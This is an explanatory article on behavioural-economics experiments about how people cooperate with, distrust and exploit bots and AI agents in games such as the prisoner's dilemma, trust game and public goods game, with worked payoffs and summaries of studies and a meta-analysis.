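# How people treat bots in mixed teams: cooperation, help and exploitation

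## The games and the bots used to study cooperation with machines

Human–machine cooperation is a field of behavioural research on how people act toward software agents and robots when each one's choices affect the outcome for the other or for a whole group. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all work in it. In an everyday case, a worker packs boxes next to a robot that brings her the parts. The robot is slow today and has just got stuck. She can take a minute from her own work to free it and keep the line running, or she can leave it stuck and keep packing. Researchers want to know whether she treats the robot as she would a slow colleague, and what influences her decision.

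A bot is a software agent or robot that makes its own moves in a game or task. To cooperate is to give up something to benefit a partner or the group. To defect is to choose what benefits oneself more at their expense. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, use "cooperation" in a similar behavioural sense and add that it does not imply that the person and the machine have equivalent motives. Helping is one-sided cooperation, as when a worker gives up a minute for a robot whether or not it will ever do anything for her. Free-riding means sharing in what a group produces while contributing little or nothing, as when a worker leaves every jam to the rest of the shift and collects the same team bonus.

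### The two-player games

Real workplaces mix many motives, so most of the evidence comes from short games that people play for money. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version that *The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go* draws on, each of two players starts with 40 cents and decides how much to transfer to the other, and the experimenter doubles every transfer. Players there could send any part of the 40 cents. If they can only send all of it or none, the payoffs in cents are:

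| | Partner sends 40 | Partner keeps 40 |
|---|---|---|
| You send 40 | you 80, partner 80 | you 0, partner 120 |
| You keep 40 | you 120, partner 0 | you 40, partner 40 |

Keeping earns a player 40 cents more than sending, whatever the partner does. If the partner sends, keeping earns 120 cents and sending earns 80; if the partner keeps, keeping earns 40 and sending earns nothing. But two players who both send get 80 cents each, twice what they get if they both keep. An observer can't tell from the choice alone why a player kept. She may have expected the partner to send and wanted the 120 cents, which is exploitation, or she may have expected the partner to keep and not wanted to end up with nothing.

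Many experiments repeat the game with the same partner, so that players can respond to each other. Two simple strategies are common. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, and grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every round after that.

In the trust game, one player can send any part of a sum to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures how far the first player will rely on the second, and the amount returned measures how the second player treats someone who has already taken a risk.

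In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between herself and another player, who has no move. The recipient cannot reward or punish her, so she cannot expect anything she gives to earn her something in return.

### The public goods game

The public goods game puts the same conflict in a group setting. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a standard form of it. Four players each receive 100 tokens in every round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who contributed nothing.

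If all four contribute everything, the pot of 400 grows to 600 and each player earns 150. If one player keeps everything, the other three put in 300, which grows to 450 and gives each player 112.5. The one who kept her tokens still has them, so she earns 212.5 and the others earn 112.5. The remaining cases follow in the same way:

| Players who contribute all 100 | Each contributor earns | Each keeper earns |
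|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | – |
| 3 | 112.5 | 212.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| 0 | – | 100 |

A player who contributes *c* tokens earns 100 − *c* + (1.5 × pot) / 4. Each token she contributes returns 1.5/4, or 0.375 of a token, to her, so she loses 0.625 while the group gains half a token. Switching from contributing everything to keeping everything gains her 62.5 tokens, whatever the others contribute. *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* gives the general rule. With *n* players and a pot multiplied by *r*, each unit returns *r*/*n* to its giver, so a player earns more by keeping her tokens if *r* is smaller than *n*, and the group earns more when everyone contributes if *r* is larger than 1. The game is a dilemma only when both conditions hold. If the experimenter multiplied the pot by five, even a selfish player in a group of four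 would contribute everything.

Many people do not simply maximize their own payoff. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr asked participants how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, meaning they contributed more when others did. About a third entered zero at every level. This mixture can explain why contributions in repeated games usually start fairly high and then fall, because conditional cooperators cut back when the total is lower than they hoped.

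Later researchers summarised the schedule as a single number. *The determinants of trust* uses the slope of a line fitted to each person's answers. A slope of one means that she gives one more token for each one-token rise in the others' average contribution, and a slope of zero means that she ignores what they give. A negative slope would mean that she compensates, giving more when others give less so that the group still reaches its goal. The paper also treats conditional cooperation as a proxy for reciprocity, the tendency to reward cooperative behaviour and punish uncooperative behaviour. It is an imperfect proxy in a group, because a player who cuts her contribution to punish one free-rider also hurts the two members who contributed.

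### What "bot" has meant

Researchers have used the word "bot", and similar terms such as "computer player" and "machine", for very different things. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) describe a range from programs with a few if-else rules to generative models that learn from data, and from pure software to humanoid robots.

Most of the bots in economic games are simple. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players. In around half of them, the program followed an equilibrium strategy, which a self-interested player could not improve on if the others kept to theirs. In a one-shot public goods game, that means contributing nothing. Other programs followed a fixed pattern, adapted to the participant's moves as tit-for-tat does, or replayed choices that human participants had made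 in an earlier session. McKee and colleagues (2024), whose work Yasseri and colleagues discuss, put people in a social dilemma with agents that learn to play by trial and error.

Physical robots have a body and often a voice, which can change how people respond to them. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, mentions one in which people were unwilling to follow an order to destroy a tower that a robot had built if the robot protested and started "sobbing".

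Language models are the newest partners. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and let some of them chat with it beforehand. Experimenters fully control the moves of a scripted partner, but with a language model they have to measure the partner's moves as well as the participant's. In this study, the model opened cooperatively and rarely defected first.

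Results can also depend on what participants know about the program, even when the code is the same. In most of the experiments that March reviewed, the experimenters explained the computer's behaviour in detail. For someone who knows exactly what a program will do, choosing a move is close to an arithmetic problem. In the study by Mutzner and colleagues, participants knew at most that one member was an AI, and had to guess how it would play.

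### Why experimenters vary the label and the behaviour separately

If people cooperate less with a bot than with a human partner, they may be reacting to what the bot did, since bots and people often play differently, or to the knowledge that it is a bot. Simply comparing human and machine partners does not show which. Researchers therefore separate the partner label, which is what participants are told about the partner, from the partner's actual behaviour. The machine penalty is the drop in cooperation caused by labelling a partner as a machine rather than a human.

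Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) paired people with a human or a bot and told them, truly or falsely, which of the two they had. Mutzner and colleagues used a public goods game in which every group had three people and one bot. They told some participants that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Under each label, the bot followed one of three scripts: it contributed all 100 tokens every round, matched the group's previous average, or contributed nothing. Varying the label and the script independently separates people's response to the label from their response to how the bot played.

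This experiment tests the effect of the label directly. Its comparison of bot behaviours is weaker, because participants saw only the group's total and their own payoff. When a bot gives 100 tokens instead of zero, everyone's payoff rises by 37.5, but nobody can tell which member was responsible.

### Deception and disbelief

An experiment that combines every label with every behaviour has to deceive some participants, because they must play against a bot labelled as human. Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants, and March's review excluded studies that did. Its conclusions therefore apply mainly to people who knew they were facing a computer, rather than to people who believed a bot was human.

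In studies that use deception, some participants see through it. Of the 236 people in the final sample of Mutzner and colleagues, 44 (18.6%) said afterwards that they had at some point doubted the description of their group. If a fifth of a sample ignores the label, a real machine penalty will look about a fifth smaller than it is. This problem is most serious for a finding of "no difference", because widespread disbelief would produce the same result. The researchers repeated their analysis without the doubters and reached the same conclusion, though the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

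Experimenters can avoid the problem without deceiving participants. One way is to have a computer replay the choices of earlier human participants. The computer then behaves like a person but can be truthfully labelled a machine, so the experimenter can compare it with live human partners. However, it cannot respond to anything the participant does, so this method cannot be used to study reciprocity over several rounds. Another option is to leave people uncertain. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in an experiment that March describes, ran two trading markets with only human traders. The traders in one market knew this, and those in the other knew only that computers might be taking part. Price bubbles were smaller in the second market, so expecting that computers might be present was enough to change behaviour.

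### Social actors or tools

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that computers have no feelings. This idea is called "computers are social actors". In its classic test of politeness, from 1994, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants who evaluated it on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, while those who evaluated it on an identical computer in another room gave 4.5. People are similarly polite when they evaluate a teacher face to face. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, extended the idea from politeness to effort. Their participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, and there was some evidence of retaliation.

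The politeness result did not replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original procedure with 132 people and found an average score of 5.7 in both conditions. The original comparison had about ten people per group. Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially while the machines are new, and that desktop computers no longer are. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data and so been polite in both rooms. This is consistent with the scores, which are both close to the old same-computer score.

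How people treat newer machines is less clear. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* starts from the expectation that people still apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues. *One size fits all?* reports that people acted less prosocially toward robots than toward humans on a test of social mindfulness, even after the researchers adapted the test to robots. Chugunova and Sele take a middle position that fits most of this work. They hold that people respond to machines socially, but with less emotion and less concern for social rules than they show one another.

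Economists have mostly started from the rival expectation that people treat a computer player as a tool. If the computer's moves are fixed in advance, there is no point in rewarding or punishing it, and if it receives no money, there is no reason to feel generous or envious toward it. March explains that economists have therefore used computer players to remove social motives. The experiment in that review closest to the slow robot is by Corgnet and colleagues (2019), who found that people put in less effort when their team included a computer player, especially when the team was paid as a unit.

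The two expectations often predict the same behaviour. Someone who sees a tit-for-tat program as a tool should still cooperate with it over many rounds, because it defects in the round after any defection. One-shot games distinguish the two expectations better. Someone who sees computers as tools should contribute nothing when playing a single round of a public goods game with three of them.

Most people contribute something even when they are grouped with computers. In the public goods experiments that March reviewed, contributions were around 50% lower with computers than with people, and researchers have attributed the remaining half to confusion about the rules. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an even smaller drop. In a laboratory that forbids deception, 845 people filled in one contribution schedule for a group of humans and another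 for a group of computers. They knew that the computers would contribute at random and that, with computers, only their own earnings were at stake. They gave the computers 89% as much as they gave the humans. Of the participants, 76% cooperated conditionally with humans and 69% with computers, and only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans while giving the computers nothing. The schedule itself may have encouraged this, since asking people what they would give at each level of others' giving suggests that their own giving should depend on it.

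Besides being confused, some participants may have carried over habits from dealing with people, which would fit the social-actor idea, or may not have believed that their partners were computers. Researchers dispute how much confusion there is. Wang and colleagues (2024) made participants pass a quiz before playing, counted at most 4% of them as misunderstanding the game, and concluded that confusion could not explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the participants in one of those experiments still answered wrongly when asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, as the constant gain of 62.5 tokens in the four-player game illustrates. A contribution to a group of computers is therefore weak evidence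 of goodwill toward them. The difference between what people give under a human label and under a machine label is easier to interpret, because people who misread the payoffs are likely to give too much in both cases.

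## Exploiting a bot and distrusting it are different things

A machine penalty can come from distrust, when people defect to protect themselves because they expect the machine to defect. It can also come from exploitation, when people defect even though they expect the machine to cooperate.

The difference matters to anyone designing such a machine. A worker who leaves a robot stuck because she doubts it will ever do its share might start helping once she sees that it does. But a worker who exploits the robot already believes it will do its share, so telling her how reliable it is won't make her help, and may make her more comfortable leaving the work to it.

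### Asking people what they expect

Experimenters can separate the two explanations by asking each participant for a prediction as well as a choice. A participant in a prisoner's dilemma then falls into one of four cells:

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the partner to cooperate | Returns the expected cooperation | Exploits the partner |
| Expects the partner to defect | Gives without expecting a return | Protects herself |

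If people distrust bots, fewer of them will be in the top row when the partner is a bot. If people exploit bots, as many will be in the top row as with human partners, but more of those people will be on the right.

The exploitation rate is the share of players who defect among those who expect their partner to cooperate. If 60 of 100 players expect cooperation and 15 of those 60 defect, the rate is 25%. Dividing by all 100 players would be misleading, because players who expect defection have no cooperation to exploit. If only 20 players expected cooperation and 10 of them defected, the exploitation rate would rise to 50%, but exploiters would fall from 15% to 10% of the whole group.

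### Nine experiments on exploitation and distrust

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. Distrust was plausible because earlier research had found that people avoid forecasting algorithms even after watching the algorithms outperform them. The nine online experiments recruited 1,975 participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one game once, with either another participant or an AI agent, for 50 cents plus a bonus of up to two dollars. The researchers chose one-shot games because in repeated games people also consider their reputation and respond to earlier moves, which makes the reasons for a choice harder to identify.

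The experiments involved no deception. The researchers recorded how often people cooperated with each other in a game, then programmed the AI agent to cooperate at the same rate. They told participants that the agent was software that made its own choices and that its developers wanted it to respond to outcomes much as people do. Participants also had to pass a comprehension test on the payoffs, which 2,713 of the 5,618 people who logged in failed. Confusion about the rules is therefore less of a problem than in many public goods experiments, though the results describe only the more attentive people who signed up.

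The first four experiments used four games, with points worth two cents each:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 70 points each and two defectors 30 each. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 100 and left the other with nothing.
- The trust game was a yes-or-no version. The first player could end the game at 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player.
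- Chicken had the same payoffs for mutual cooperation and the same 100 points for defecting on a cooperator. However, a player who cooperated with a defector still earned 20, and two defectors both earned nothing.
- In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators earned 100 points each. A player who chose the other option earned a safe 50 whatever the partner did, and a lone cooperator earned nothing.

The table shows percentages, first for human partners and then for AI partners. The last column is the exploitation rate, calculated from the counts that Karpus and colleagues report.

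| Game and role | Points gained by defecting on a cooperator | Expected cooperation (human / AI) | Cooperated (human / AI) | Defected despite expecting cooperation (human / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | +30 | 79 / 83 | 75 / 34 | 20 / 65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +30 | 59 / 52 | 49 / 36 | 29 / 46 |
| Chicken | +30 | 67 / 70 | 69 / 56 | 27 / 43 |
| Trust game, first player | −40 | 56 / 55 | 74 / 78 | 9 / 14 |
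| Stag Hunt | −50 | 78 / 79 | 86 / 80 | 2 / 9 |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any of the games, but their behaviour towards them did. The largest gap was among second players in the trust game, where three quarters returned the cooperation of a human and about a third returned that of an AI agent. Distrust cannot explain this gap, because second players chose only if the first player had already cooperated, so their partner could no longer exploit them.

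In Chicken, a player who expects her partner to defect does better by cooperating, because she then earns 20 points instead of nothing. If people distrusted AI agents and played for their own benefit, they would have cooperated with them more often than with humans, but they cooperated less often.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 36% of people cooperated with the AI agent and 49% with a human. Distrust might account for part of this gap, since slightly fewer people expected cooperation from the AI agent (52%, against 59% for a human). Of the 52 people who expected the AI agent to cooperate, 28 cooperated themselves, as did 8 of the 49 who expected it to defect. If 59% had expected cooperation and people had otherwise acted the same way, cooperation with the AI agent would have risen only to about 38%, so most of the gap comes from what people did when they expected cooperation.

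These calculations depend on honest predictions, but the researchers did not pay participants for accurate ones. They feared that payment would encourage hedging, since a player could cooperate, predict defection and earn something either way. Without payment, though, someone who has just defected may excuse it by saying that she expected her partner to defect too. If people feel a greater need for that excuse with a human, the calculations would undercount exploitation of humans and overstate the difference between human and bot partners. In the games where players moved simultaneously, half of the participants predicted before choosing and half afterwards, and the order made no difference to how often they cooperated.

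The evidence is also stronger in some games than in others. The trust game result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are 13 percentage points each, with about 100 people per group, and are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the more common two-tailed test, both would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The researchers registered their plans in advance for the later experiments but not for these.

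Experiments five to eight repeated the trust game with 422 people and Chicken with 214, all facing an AI agent. For half of them, the researchers removed the description of how the agent was meant to reason, in case it had made the agent seem unusually human. They told the other half that the agent's earnings would go to an institution it represented. Under both descriptions, people expected the agent to cooperate as much as a human would, but second players in the trust game still exploited it more. The Chicken result was less stable, as people cooperated with the agent more than before. Karpus and colleagues attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The original experiments ran in early 2019 and the repeats in 2020. The repeats had no new group with human partners, so it is unclear how much the pandemic had changed cooperation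 among people.

### Why it matters that the gap follows the payoffs

People cooperated less with AI agents than with humans in the three roles where defecting on a cooperator gained a player 30 points. In the two roles where it lost the player points, cooperation rates with AI agents and humans did not differ significantly. This pattern rules out distrust and several other explanations for the difference.

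Distrust should have had its clearest effect on the first player in the trust game. That player can stop the game and keep a guaranteed 30 points, or continue and end with nothing if the partner defects. Anyone who doubted the AI agent had good reason to stop, yet 78% continued with an AI agent and 74% with a human. People were willing to rely on the agent when doing so was in their interest.

The researchers included the Stag Hunt to test whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who expects her partner to cooperate can choose the safe option and finish with 50 points to the partner's zero, but she would have earned 50 more by cooperating. Someone who mainly wanted to beat a machine might accept that loss, but few people did. A general dislike of machines should also have lowered cooperation in this game, but the drop from 86% to 80% was small enough to be chance.

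People did show slight distrust of the AI agent in the Stag Hunt. Among those who predicted cooperation, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an agent. Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to people being less sure of their prediction when the partner was an agent. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better bet only if a player thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so a little extra doubt can change the choice. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, people were about equally confident in their predictions for both partners.

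The results also differ from the usual pattern of bias against human outsiders. In earlier research with the same kinds of games, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them. Here, people expected as much cooperation from AI agents as from humans, but still cooperated less with the agents.

People may hold back from exploiting a human but not a machine because they dislike ending up with much more than another person and do not mind ending up with much more than a program. The researchers also suggest that people see cooperation as an exchange of sacrifices. When a human cooperates, she gives up a chance to earn more, and the other player feels that he should give something up as well. A program that cooperates has only done what its developers built it to do, so there is no sacrifice to return. Participants' written reasons fit either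 idea. People who cooperated with an AI agent more often cited their own interest, while those who cooperated with a human more often cited the interest of both, so even equal rates of cooperation can come from different motives.

The experiments do not distinguish between these two accounts, and neither account implies that exploiting the agent was wrong or irrational. In most of the experiments, nothing suggested that anyone would receive the agent's points.

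### Kindness and guilt

In the trust game, the first player may cooperate out of self-interest, expecting the second player to cooperate in return and so to earn 70 points instead of 30. The second player may therefore not see the move as a favour. For their ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a three-move game in which one player has to be kind.

The first player either ends the game or passes the move to the second player, who can end it or pass it back. If the move comes back, the first player either splits the money, for a dollar each, or takes two dollars and leaves the second player with nothing. The second player risks getting nothing by passing back and can earn no more than by stopping, so her only reason to do it is to benefit the first player. A first player who passes at the start and takes everything at the end has relied on the second player's kindness and then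 exploited it. These moves show what the first player expected, so the researchers did not need to ask.

Among 326 participants, 86% of first players passed at the start with a human partner and 91% with an AI agent, so they relied on the agent at least as readily. When the partner was kind and the game reached its last move, 43% split the money with a human (49 decisions) and 22% with an AI agent (51 decisions). This preregistered experiment supports the trust game result without relying on what participants said they expected.

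The researchers also asked people to rate their guilt about the outcome, along with five other emotions, from 0 to 6. First players who had exploited an AI agent by taking everything reported significantly less guilt than those who had done the same to a human. This was the largest difference between human and AI partners in any of the games.

The guilt comparison covers only people who chose to exploit, 28 with a human partner and 40 with an AI agent. With a human partner, the people most prone to guilt probably chose to share, which would tend to lower the average guilt among those who exploited. The true difference may therefore be larger than measured. On the other hand, people may report guilt about exploiting a person because they think they ought to feel it. Participants were asked about guilt after they chose, so the result cannot show that they exploited the agent because they expected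 to feel less guilt. They may have chosen for some other reason and then felt little guilt.

All of these participants were in the United States, and the pattern may not hold everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans in two of the same games.

### A laboratory experiment with no gap in one-shot games

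*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) also collected both choices and expectations, but in a laboratory. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. They were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in one-shot games, but less likely to in games that ran for a fixed number of rounds.

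The researchers also defined exploitation as defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. They found that people who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human. This agrees with the main finding of Karpus and colleagues, but the equal cooperation in one-shot games differs from their prisoner's dilemma result.

The two one-shot results may conflict less than they seem to. The earlier study found a 13-point gap, but with about 100 people in each group, its data are compatible with anything from almost no gap to one of about 27 points. If the true gap is around five points, a gap could easily appear in one experiment and not in the next.

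People can also cooperate equally often with humans and agents but exploit them at different rates. In an invented example, 50 of 100 players expect a human to cooperate and 15 of those 50 defect, while 60 of 100 expect an agent to cooperate and 25 of those 60 defect. If everyone who expects defection also defects, 35 people cooperate in each group, but the exploitation rate is 30% with the human and 42% with the agent. An experiment that records only cooperation can miss this difference.

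The studies also differed in ways that could have produced a real gap in their results. The agent in the later experiment acted on behalf of a human, which may have restrained the people who played with it. They also played in a laboratory, whereas the American participants worked alone online for small sums. Because several things changed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered.

How sure a player is that her partner will cooperate may also matter. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, she has to guess, and she can lose out by guessing wrong. In a repeated game, she can become fairly sure after watching her partner cooperate for several rounds. The second player in the American trust game knew that her partner had cooperated, and the gap there was 41 points, compared with 13 in the prisoner's dilemma. The gap was 21 points in the three-move game, where the first player also knew that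 her partner had cooperated. An effect of certainty would explain why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found less cooperation with agents only in repeated games. Neither study tested this directly, though, and repetition also lets a player punish a defection and gives her a reason to keep cooperating while many rounds remain.

### What the pooled evidence adds

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) combined 146 studies that compared people's responses to human and artificial partners. They included only two-party interactions in which both kinds of partner behaved and performed alike, so differences in partners' performance should not affect the results. They sorted the responses into 23 types and analysed each separately.

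They report each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means that people showed less of the response toward the artificial partner. These are the types that bear most directly on exploitation and distrust:

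| Response | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game. If responses follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means the average person with a human partner acts more prosocially than about 74% of people with an artificial one. Moral engagement includes moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Behavioural trust means making oneself vulnerable to the partner, for example by taking a risk that brings a gain only if the partner responds well.

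The trust figures are evidence against distrust as a general explanation of exploitation. Across 18 studies, people took risks on artificial partners about as readily as on humans, as first players did in the American trust game. Results for self-reported trust are less clear, and the data are compatible with slightly lower trust in artificial partners. The first two rows suggest that people care less about what happens to an artificial partner. Caring less would make exploitation easier, but it is not the same as exploitation. Someone who gives a bot little in a dictator game is being less generous, but she is not taking advantage of its cooperation, because the bot has done nothing for her.

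The prosocial figure comes from only nine studies, which contributed ten estimates. The estimates agree fairly well, and the confidence interval is far from zero. But Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings, only in categories with at least ten studies, which excluded the prosocial and moral categories. The review also left out unpublished work, where null results are most likely to be found. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its exact size is uncertain.

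The result for strategic economic behaviour fits the exploitation claim least well. It covers choices in economic games where each player's outcome depends on the other's move, the setting where people are supposed to exploit machines. The pooled difference is close to zero, and a Bayesian analysis found the data about four times more likely if there is no difference than if there is one. The first four experiments by Karpus and colleagues show much larger effects. These are about 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, and about 1.0 for second players in the trust game, when converted to the same scale with the standard formula for yes-or-no choices.

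Part of the discrepancy could arise because Zhou and colleagues grouped choices by type and did not separate games in which people gain by defecting on a cooperator from games in which they do not. If people exploit machines only when they gain by it, an average over both kinds of game will understate the effect. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a simple average over all five roles in the American data, including the two in which defecting brought no gain, is still about 0.35, well outside the pooled interval. The grouping also involved judgement, since the reviewers drew up their categories after seeing which responses the studies had measured, and returning a partner's cooperation could reasonably count as either strategic or prosocial.

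The pooled figure therefore rules out the broad claim that people play economic games much more selfishly whenever their partner is a machine. It is compatible with the narrower claim that people exploit a machine more than a human when they are confident it will cooperate, they gain by defecting, and they have little reason to care about the machine's earnings. An average of overall choices cannot test the narrower claim because it does not account for what people expected. Only studies that record expectations, or let people move after their partner has cooperated, can test it.

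Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no experiments with generative AI that met the criteria for their meta-analysis. Distrust may play a larger part with newer machines, at least when they stand in for people. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reported on a study in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making decisions for the person they were dealing with, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was involved.

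## Who gains when a bot is treated well

A player who cooperates with another person in a prisoner's dilemma gives up money so that the other person has more. A bot has no use for money, so when a player cooperates with one, whether anybody benefits depends on what the experimenter does with the bot's earnings.

### Where a bot's earnings go

Experimenters can handle a bot's earnings in four ways. They can tell participants that nobody will receive the earnings or that the machine "keeps" them, take the earnings back themselves, give them to a real person such as another participant, or leave unexplained where they go.

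When a bot's earnings go to nobody, the money stays in the research budget, just as it does when the earnings return to the experimenter. The two arrangements differ in what participants know, and a thoughtful participant may work out that giving to a bot saves the experimenter money.

For *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) read the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners. In 132 of them, participants were told nothing about the machine's earnings. In 14 they were told that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. In the other nine they were told that the money went to a person, who was the programmer in two experiments and someone uninvolved in seven. Most evidence on generosity toward machines therefore comes from people who had to guess whether anyone would benefit.

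### The same machine with different beneficiaries

Von Schenk and colleagues then tested how much the arrangement matters. They recruited 1,198 people in the United States through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. The 899 who made decisions each played one of two games for 30 rounds. One randomly drawn round determined the payment.

In the dictator game, participants chose between two ways of dividing money, one of them more generous to the partner. In the reciprocity game, the partner moved first, and could either take a fixed outcome or let the participant choose between the two divisions. In some rounds, the fixed outcome would have paid the partner more and the participant less than either division, so letting the participant choose was kind. In the other rounds, letting the participant choose was unkind, because the fixed outcome would have paid the participant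 more and the partner less. The machine partner was a program that the researchers had trained to imitate human partners' choices.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six descriptions of the partner. The table combines both games.

| Partner and beneficiary | More generous option chosen |
|---|---|
| Another participant | 29.9% |
| Machine, earnings go to an uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
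| Machine, earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no explanation | 14.5% |
| Machine, which keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody receives the earnings | 9.4% |

People were much more generous to a machine when a person received its earnings. Naming an uninvolved participant as the beneficiary closed about two thirds of the gap in generosity between a human partner and a machine with no stated beneficiary. In the dictator game, it almost doubled sharing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. People treated the machine the same way when the named beneficiary was its programmer, although the programmer was one of the researchers and returned the money to the research budget.

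A gap of about six percentage points remained between giving to a person directly and giving to a person through a machine. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the machine makes the recipient seem more distant. They report a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*, nearly the same measure as Hedges' *g*) of under 0.1 for this gap and more than 1 for the gaps between a human partner and the three kinds of machine without a named beneficiary. The second figure looks high for gaps of 15 to 21 points. The standard conversion for yes-or-no choices gives about 0.5 to 0.8, which is still medium to large.

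The researchers also estimated how much weight people put on the partner's earnings. For a player who is ahead of her partner, their model is:

satisfaction = (1 − β) × own earnings + β × partner's earnings

With a human partner, β was 0.35, so a player who was ahead would give up about 53 pence to raise the partner's earnings by a pound. When a person received the machine's earnings, β was about 0.25, and the player would give up about 31 pence. In the other three machine conditions, β was close to zero. Players who were behind put almost no weight on the partner's earnings, whether the partner was a human or a machine.

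People therefore treated humans and machines differently mainly when they were ahead, as a player is after exploiting a cooperative partner. This supports the suggestion by Karpus and colleagues that people mind being far ahead of a person but not of a program. It also shows that people feel a somewhat weaker form of this discomfort when a person benefits from the program's earnings.

Reciprocity also depended on whether a person received the partner's earnings. After a kind first move by a human partner, people increased the weight they placed on that partner's earnings by 0.13. They responded similarly to a kind first move by a machine if a person received the machine's earnings, but otherwise the move had no detectable effect.

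However, people sometimes exploit a machine even when its earnings go to a beneficiary. In the American trust game, second players exploited the AI agent more than they exploited humans, even when its earnings went to an institution. People may care less about an institution than about an individual. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no drop in cooperation in one-shot games with an agent that played on behalf of a person.

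### Convenient beliefs about the money

People who received no explanation were about as selfish as those who knew the machine kept its earnings. When asked after the game what they thought happened to the money, 41.9% of them said nobody received it and only 3.8% said it stayed with the experimenter.

The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play. Only 18.2% of this group thought that nobody received the money, while 21.4% thought that the experimenter kept it. Unlike participants who had just kept money for themselves, these people had no motive to believe that nobody had lost by it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form self-serving beliefs about a machine's earnings.

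The comparison supports this conclusion, but players stated their beliefs after making 30 choices, so some may have acted selfishly first and adopted the belief later as an excuse. The researchers also recruited players and readers separately rather than assigning them at random from one sample, and a different assistant sorted the readers' answers. Still, the difference is large. This is a problem for the 132 experiments that gave participants no explanation, because low generosity in them may partly reflect a belief that nobody would benefit.

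### What a contribution returns to the humans

In a group, a contribution pays several members at once, so the number of bots matters as well as the destination of their earnings. In the four-player game with a pot multiplied by 1.5, each token contributed returns 0.375 to every member. If the bots' earnings are worthless to everyone, only the humans' shares count:

| Humans | Bots | Returned to the humans per token | Humans' combined gain if they all contribute 100 |
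|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | +200 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.125 | +37.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | −50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.375 | −62.5 |

With three humans and one bot, the humans as a group still earn slightly more by contributing than by keeping their tokens. With two humans and two bots, they earn less by contributing, even if both bots contribute everything. In that case, each human earns 150 if both humans contribute and 175 if both keep their tokens.

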